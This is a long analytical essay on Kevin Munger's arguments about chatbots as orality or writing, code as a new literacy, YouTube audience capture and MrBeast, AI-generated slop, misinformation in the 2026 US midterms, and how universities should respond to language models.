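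If conversation itself creates the illusion, designers could build systems that don't converse. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues for more of them. They would be closer to Google, Munger's point of comparison, than a chatbot with better grammar.

### The artificial world

In *The Whirlpool of the Artificial*, published in October, Munger (2024) considers the place where people meet machines. He writes that people are talking about AI because "the websites are doing things we never thought websites could do". He argues that somebody has to create an artificial world before a non-human intelligence can do anything, and he defines artificial intelligence as intelligence within such a world. He accepts that human intelligence becomes artificial there too, because nothing distinguishes what people do in it from what the other actors do.

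In online chess, for example, the site receives a move as a pair of squares, whether a child, a grandmaster or a program chose it. "Indistinguishable" is true of the single move, which is all the opponent sees. It is too strong if it means that nobody could ever tell, because chess sites catch cheats by looking for patterns over many moves.

The definition is broad enough to make an accountant with a spreadsheet an artificial intelligence, yet it seems to leave out a driverless car, which moves through real streets. Munger might reply that the car's sensors turn the street into data first. But the idea changes the problem he had set himself in 2023, when machines were passing for people and a grammatical mark could expose them. If people also become more like machines whenever they enter the artificial space, marking the machines' sentences will not be enough.

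### Writing, talk or neither

A typed conversation with a chatbot is difficult to classify as writing or speech. The user can reread and save it like any document, but replies arrive within seconds and the user is addressing only one listener.

Munger argued in 2023 that exchanging text with a language model isn't writing. He pointed out that people who "talk to" Google use words, but nobody thinks they are writing or mistakes the list of results for a person. His test seems to be whether a human being meant something by the text. The model's replies fail that test. The user's messages are a less clear case, because someone who spends an hour explaining a family quarrel to a chatbot means a great deal by what they type.

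Gordon Brander's essay *LLMs and hyper-orality* treats conversation with a language model as a form of speech. Brander describes a friend who trained a model on his own blog, turning a fixed text into an exchange in which visitors could ask questions and follow the answers from one idea to the next. He thinks this is what happens when people "compost" an internet's worth of writing, and he calls the result hyper-orality. He expects it to make authors less important and to let everybody tell stories together, with the danger that competing stories will crowd out any shared sense of what is true. But several of the oral habits he takes from Ong depend on a group, as when a tale survives because people keep repeating it to each other. A private chat has no such group, so his comparison works better for what people post afterwards.

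In *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*, Varshney (2025) argues that language models compose in a similar way to the oral poets Milman Parry and Albert Lord studied in Yugoslavia. These singers could not read, and they performed long epics without having memorised them. They built each line at speed from formulas, stock phrases that fit the metre. A language model likewise learns patterns from an enormous tradition and produces its answer in one pass, a fragment of a word at a time, and cannot go back. Varshney also calls the models illiterate because they process these fragments rather than letters, which is why ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

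Varshney gives the most precise of the three accounts and says under what conditions it would stop being true. He accepts that a system that compares several drafts or edits its own answer comes closer to a writer. Many current models generate long stretches of reasoning before they reply, so his comparison fits them less well than it fitted the first ChatGPT. The comparison also covers only how the words are produced. A singer performs in front of an audience that already knows the story, while chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer.

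In his interview with Martha Schwendener, Wiebe suggests a view closer to Flusser's: generated text looks like a line of thought but is the surface of a program, and readers are mistaken to ask only literary questions about it. "Neither" seems the best answer for the machine's half, for roughly the reason Munger gave. The user's half is writing whenever the user makes the effort to set out a thought. Chatbots therefore don't fit well with Munger's later theory of neo-orality, in which people use text mainly for feeling and mood. Many users want a precise answer and have to write a fairly precise question to get it.

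### Code as the new literacy

By 2026 Munger was optimistic that language models would let everyone write code by translating their thoughts into the language of the computer. In *we need to talk*, he argues that people can save the values of literary culture only by developing a real digital literacy to balance digital orality, and that more essays will not do this. He recommends "digital writing, that is, code", which he calls "writing in the native language of the internet".

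The idea follows from Flusser's forecast that code would help to replace the alphabet, and it has attractions. Code is linear and exact, and a program that contains a mistake may fail to run, however convincing it looks. Someone who could never have afforded a programmer can now get a custom tool, and may depend a little less on what the platforms offer.

But a person who prompts for code has not learned to write it, just as a merchant who dictated letters to a scribe could use writing without becoming literate. This is a serious problem under Munger's own theory. If the linear, logical habits he values come from the effort of learning to write, a machine that removes the effort will not produce them. England's education department makes a similar assumption. Its standards that discourage "I" also tell companies not to give learners full solutions by default, and to offer hints until the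 learner has made a genuine attempt.

Schwendener puts the objection in Flusser's terms. People can now make programs without knowing how to code by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe-coding. On her reading of Flusser, freedom requires understanding a program well enough to work against it, and a user without that understanding remains a functionary. A person who cannot read the code an LLM has produced is in much the same position as Flusser's photographer, with the model's maker in place of the camera's maker.

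Munger could reply that prompting teaches part of the skill. To get a working program, a user has to decide exactly what it should do, test it and describe what went wrong. This takes disciplined thinking, and some users will become curious about the code itself. The reply is partly reasonable, but it makes the new literacy depend on the old one, since people who cannot write a clear request will get worse programs. It is also a guess about how people learn, and Munger offers no evidence for it.

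The 2026 proposal is mostly compatible with the pronoun essay, though it may look like a reversal. In 2023 Munger objected to machines that imitate people, but he already thought LLMs were potentially useful for condensing written knowledge. His 2026 proposal is about people giving machines instructions. A computer that runs a program can't overestimate the human intention in it, so nobody suffers emotional fraud. The ban on "I" would also not affect the code.

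Munger's arguments are also in tension over what makes a text somebody's own. If a program generated from a prompt is a translation of the user's thoughts, a student could say the same of an essay that ChatGPT produced from three lines of instruction. Munger needs a reason to treat the two differently, and the 2023 essay suggests that people represent themselves in prose, while they usually judge a program by whether it works. That distinction is defensible, but it greatly weakens the claim that code can take over from literary writing, which mattered to him partly because people put themselves into it.

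Munger's remedy has changed more than his view of language models. In 2023 he wanted a law that would bind companies, and in 2026 he hopes individuals will learn to program this way. Yet they will mostly do it by chatting with an LLM, through the kind of interface he wanted to change. He doesn't mention pronouns in the later essay or explain why he no longer presses for the law.

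## Platforms, AI content and the loss of older forms of authority

Munger made his most detailed study of how a platform programs its users by looking at American political videos. Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, borrows Flusser's word for such a system and describes a loop:

1. YouTube counts the audience. Views, likes and subscriber numbers are public, so viewers and creators both see them, and everyone knows that everyone else does.
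2. Creators study the counts. Early film executives sometimes judged a picture's reception by weighing the fan mail. A YouTuber's figures arrive ready-made and are hard to ignore.
3. Creators change what they make. Many advertise a video with a photograph of their own astonished face because such pictures attract clicks, and they joke about how silly this looks.
4. Viewers respond with more clicks, comments and sometimes money. YouTube counts the response, and the loop starts again.

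Munger concludes that YouTubers, whom YouTube calls "Creators", are "Creations" of their audience. He expects the feedback loop to change the people who make videos more than the people who watch them, because YouTube is a small part of most viewers' lives, while YouTubers have to watch their audience numbers constantly. The result is usually called audience capture, meaning that creators can no longer risk displeasing their followers.

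Munger thinks that the demand for extreme politics already existed, and that YouTube's audiences and creators radicalise each other. He disputes the popular theory that the site's recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to ever more extreme ones, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci put forward in the New York Times in 2018. He says several research teams looked for this "rabbit hole" and found nothing like it.

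### What the YouTube data can show

The data cover 2,205 political channels, 1.4 million videos and 85 billion views over more than fifteen years. Munger's colleague Joseph Phillips classified each channel by hand as left, right or centre, and as independent or tied to an organisation such as a broadcaster, a party or a university. Independents made up 82% of the channels but only 36% of the 25 most viewed. The top 100 channels received 49% of all views, and their order was fairly stable. Between 2021 and 2022, the median channel in that group moved 14.5 places, compared with 25 in the most turbulent year, 2016 to 2017.

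If the loop works as Munger says, independent channels should have more engaged audiences, since they depend on comments and donations while a television network mostly uploads programmes it made for broadcast. He found that independent channels in each political group did receive more likes per view than affiliated ones throughout the period.

The finding fits Munger's theory but would also fit others. For example, fans may comment more on a person they like even if that person never reads the comments. Munger calls his results descriptive and does not claim to have measured how much audiences influence creators. Phillips also gave each channel one political label, based on its latest videos, so the coding misses the changes in creators' politics that interest Munger. Dave Rubin, a commentator who moved from the centre to the right, is counted as having been on the right all along.

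From mid-2017, independent right-wing channels uploaded more videos than any other group, but their typical video had few views, and their total views grew well after their uploads did. Supply seems to have come first, contrary to the slogan that demand creates its own supply. Munger could answer that a few devoted fans were enough to encourage these creators, since comments on their videos did grow quickly. To settle this, researchers would have to follow individual creators and see whether they change their videos after their audience numbers rise or fall.

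### MrBeast and the people who ignore his rules

MrBeast, whose real name is Jimmy Donaldson, is Munger's main example of intensification, in which content aims only at more attention. He had 465 million subscribers by January 2026, according to Jacobin's *Behind MrBeast’s Cold, Dead Eyes* (2026). Harris (2026), in *MrBeast’s empire of slop*, recalls that Donaldson became known at 18 for filming himself counting to 100,000, which took 40 hours. He wanted to do something dumb that would get a lot of attention. His sets and prizes have since become enormous, and his most popular video has 902 million views. The largest sections of his company's 36-page staff guide, which was leaked in 2024, are about YouTube itself, according to Neuroscience Of's *What Mr. Beast Reveals about Audience Capture and Creativity*.

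In a January 2025 essay, Munger wrote that communication within the YouTube apparatus "has no meaning" (passage discussed in an online forum by iambateman, Salgat and colleagues, 2025). He argued that someone with a political ideology is trying to reach a goal, whereas MrBeast only wants to draw in more of the world.

The claim that MrBeast's videos have "no meaning" is too strong. One of them, "1,000 Blind People See for the First Time", presumably meant a good deal to the people who were treated. The claim is more convincing as a description of how he chooses his next video. On Munger's account, MrBeast would make more videos about snakes if viewers preferred those to videos about eye patients.

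Harris also points out that television has offered endurance tests and silly contests for decades. Its producers arrived at these formats with much cruder measurements of the audience. YouTube's loop may therefore explain the speed and scale of MrBeast's success better than it explains his taste. Harris glumly concludes that people simply like to watch this. That may be true, but a click is weak evidence for it, because people click before they have seen the video.

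Many YouTubers copy MrBeast. According to The New York Times' *They're Ignoring MrBeast's Rules of YouTube, and Thriving*, some have instead tried trusting their audience. Commenters on Munger's essay mentioned Jenny Nicholson, who releases perhaps one or two long videos a year and earns money through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a regular subscription. Another commenter replied that Nicholson first built her following with shorter, more frequent videos, so a beginner may not be able to start the way she works now. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, has 48 million subscribers and fewer than 150 videos, according to WNYC's *CrunchLabs*, and he sells subscription boxes for children.

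These creators are good evidence that a channel can succeed without constant intensification, but they may still depend on their audiences. In his book, Munger argues that the most engaged viewers have the most power over a creator, partly because some of them pay. An essayist who lives on Patreon income can ignore view counts but still has to please the patrons. If those patrons want long, careful essays, the essayist has a reason to write them. Munger's theory deals much more with how closely creators follow their audiences than with what different audiences want.

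### When a generator replaces the creator

Munger does not use the word "slop" in *we need to talk* or *Saving Academics from Themselves*, his two main essays of 2026. People have applied it to AI output since at least 2022, according to Scientific American, and a writer known as deepfates popularised it in 2024 as a term for unwanted AI-generated content. Harris applies it to MrBeast, whose videos are expensive and full of real people, so in that case the word expresses a judgement of taste.

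The closest Munger's book comes to discussing slop is a passage on children's videos. In 2017 the artist James Bridle described thousands of YouTube videos that software had apparently assembled from stock animations, audio tracks and lists of keywords. Very young children tap whatever picture is in front of them, and YouTube records the tap as demand. Munger calls these children "phantom audiences". He considers the videos the clearest proof that demand can create its own supply, since nobody has to intend anything by them, and he predicts that the videos would quickly stop appearing if the toddlers stopped tapping.

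Generative AI seems to extend this process to everyone else, though this is an inference and not Munger's own argument. A human creator makes one video, waits for the viewing figures and may become bored or ashamed. Someone with a generator can upload fifty versions, see which two get clicks and request fifty more like those. The feedback loop is faster and no longer includes a creator who might refuse. The audience still would not be making everything, because the first versions depend on the generator's training data, and a person decides to upload them and collects the money.

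Munger, following the researcher Rebecca Lewis, thinks independent YouTubers win devoted fans by seeming relatable and authentic. This implies that anonymous AI-generated videos should attract many views but few comments or donations. Researchers could test this with the ratios he used for political channels.

Some AI-generated videos do find viewers. In July 2025 the Guardian found that nine of YouTube's 100 fastest-growing channels featured AI-generated content, such as zombie football and cat soap operas, according to New England Diary. However, a channel can grow quickly from almost nothing, and the count does not measure such videos' share of all viewing.

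The loop also doesn't explain all slop. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that pays its contributors, stopped taking new submissions because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones. No reader had clicked on those stories. The people who sent them presumably wanted the fee, and sending a story had become almost effortless.

### "The Discourse"

Munger described ordinary Twitter users in similar terms before he wrote about YouTube creators. His December 2022 essay takes its title from "The Discourse", the users' ironic name for what they logged on to receive. Munger argues that they then reproduced it with small adjustments, which he calls behaving "machinically". A factory worker who repeats one movement behaves mechanically, whereas Twitter users could vary their words and still be parts of a system that produced something other than human freedom.

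Munger predicted that text generators would make communication harder, because identical words could have a great deal of human intention behind them or almost none. A thoughtful email after a job interview used to show that the applicant had made an effort, but it no longer does once software can write the same email in seconds. Munger compares the effect to hyperinflation, an apt comparison because even the emails that applicants write themselves lose value.

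Munger's remedies are less convincing. He experimented with "tweeting poorly" and recommended new slang, but admitted that the models would soon learn it. He also thought it was a mistake to look for a Twitter without Elon Musk, who had just bought the company. He preferred small groups on the chat service Discord, where members pay $5 to $10 a month and moderators enforce the rules. Alex SL replied that millions of people did want a Twitter without Musk and would not pay to join a niche community. A private group may well have better conversations, but it can't offer Twitter's direct access to ministers and experts.

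The essay is also hard to reconcile with the later book. In 2022 Munger compared The Discourse to the medieval Church, which had no means of hearing a reply, but in his book YouTube creators can hardly avoid hearing one. The two accounts are compatible only if counting people is different from listening to them. A like encourages a creator to carry on but contains no new thought, so it is not dialogue in Flusser's terms, though a comment sometimes is.

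### Is "misinformation" a category error?

In his 2024 book, Munger wrote that online misinformation threatens the foundations of liberal reason, citing the physical harm done by Covid vaccine denial. By 2026 he thought focusing on it was a category error. In *we need to talk*, he argues that "misinformation" is a literary concept that people wrongly apply to a culture that now judges by vibes rather than facts.

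This plausibly explains why corrections often fail. Someone who shares a picture because it expresses contempt for a politician may not care that the scene never happened. But even if Munger is right about how people judge what they see online, misinformation would still be a problem, because a person who refuses a vaccine over a false post can fall ill whether the post appealed to reason or to mood.

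The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some support for Munger's view and stronger evidence against it. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that, by one count, campaigns and other groups spent that sum, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that some ads used AI only in place of stock footage. Such pictures set a mood and assert very little, as Munger would expect. But there were also deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. "Misinformation" is an accurate word for this, since a voter who thought the monologue was real would have a false belief about what the candidate had said.

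Fortune also reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. If viewers judged only by vibes, a campaign would lose nothing by admitting that a scene was artificial. But some campaigns may just not have bothered to say so, and none of these figures show whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

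In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

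Someone who misses a voting deadline because of a false answer loses their vote, regardless of how the answer felt to them. Munger could reply that a person who looks up a deadline is still behaving in a literary way. But if so, literary habits survive online in an activity that elections depend on, and people still need a word for false information there.

### What universities should do

Universities have a lot to lose if credentials and citations are losing authority to vibes. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger expects universities to survive, as they have for centuries, but he fears that many social scientists will want to ban AI. He thinks this would make these academics a "dockworkers union of knowledge", which keeps out better tools to protect its members' way of life. His own practice is more pragmatic. *AI as Normal Science* describes how the journal he co-edits spent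 a summer deciding on standards for studies of LLMs and a position on reviewers who use them.

Munger is equally opposed to using AI to produce more papers. The researcher Andy Hall claimed that Claude more or less designed and carried out a published paper in one attempt over a weekend, and proposed an institution with a hundred times the output. Munger answers that the whole project becomes absurd if everyone does this. He argues that researchers become experts through the years they spend on a study, and that the article is only a relic of that experience.

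The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* that language models threaten to turn scientific work into a genre. Munger is more hopeful about form. In *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science*, he complains that the peer-reviewed PDF already forces theory, methods and results into one fixed narrative, and he wants AI to help researchers store them separately. Both could be right, since AI can make new forms possible and also make the old one very easy to imitate.

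Munger would like academics to use the time they save to read. Many have told him privately that they barely read anything, because only papers count towards tenure. His advice is good, but until universities change what they reward, ambitious researchers will use the time to write more papers.

He also wants academics to check research by amateurs, who can now get an LLM to do the statistics. One author made several beginner's mistakes with survey data when estimating how many people take GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. Munger noticed because the results were preposterous. He might have missed a wrong but believable number, which is the best argument for his proposal. Experts need checking too, and an LLM can help. Reletter's *never met a science* lists a post by Munger called "Claude found me an error in the ANES", about a long-running survey of American voters.

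Munger's remaining advice to academics is to talk to the public, preferably in short videos. He thinks they have an advantage here for now, because AI is good at writing but "still much worse at talking", and generated sound and video are less fluent than generated text. By talking he means using vocal cords to move the air between one person's mouth and another's ear, which a chatbot can't do. But a professor's voice on TikTok reaches the listener through a phone speaker, just as a synthetic voice does, so this physical advantage applies to seminars but not to short videos.

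Academics who make videos already compete with AI-generated channels, which were growing fast in 2025. By autumn 2026, political campaigns were also playing synthetic speech to voters. A scripted clip is easier to generate than a good answer to an unexpected question, so Munger may still be right about live discussion. But speaking more fluently than AI is a poor basis for a long-term plan. Academics' more durable advantage is that they are identifiable people, whom viewers can question and who lose their reputations if they make things up.

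Munger also hopes that academics can answer the public without becoming its "puppets", because their institutions give them independence. Tenure protects a professor's salary from an angry audience, but it doesn't stop anyone from enjoying an audience's approval, and younger academics, who may be the most likely to make videos, often don't have tenure yet. Munger himself complains that a bad study that goes viral still helps its author get tenure. In 2024 he was more worried about this, and warned that the more academics seek relevance, the more their incentives resemble those of YouTubers.

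His YouTube data suggest that professors who do not need to please an audience may also find it harder to win devoted viewers. Phillips counted university lecture series among the affiliated channels, which received fewer likes per view than the independent ones.
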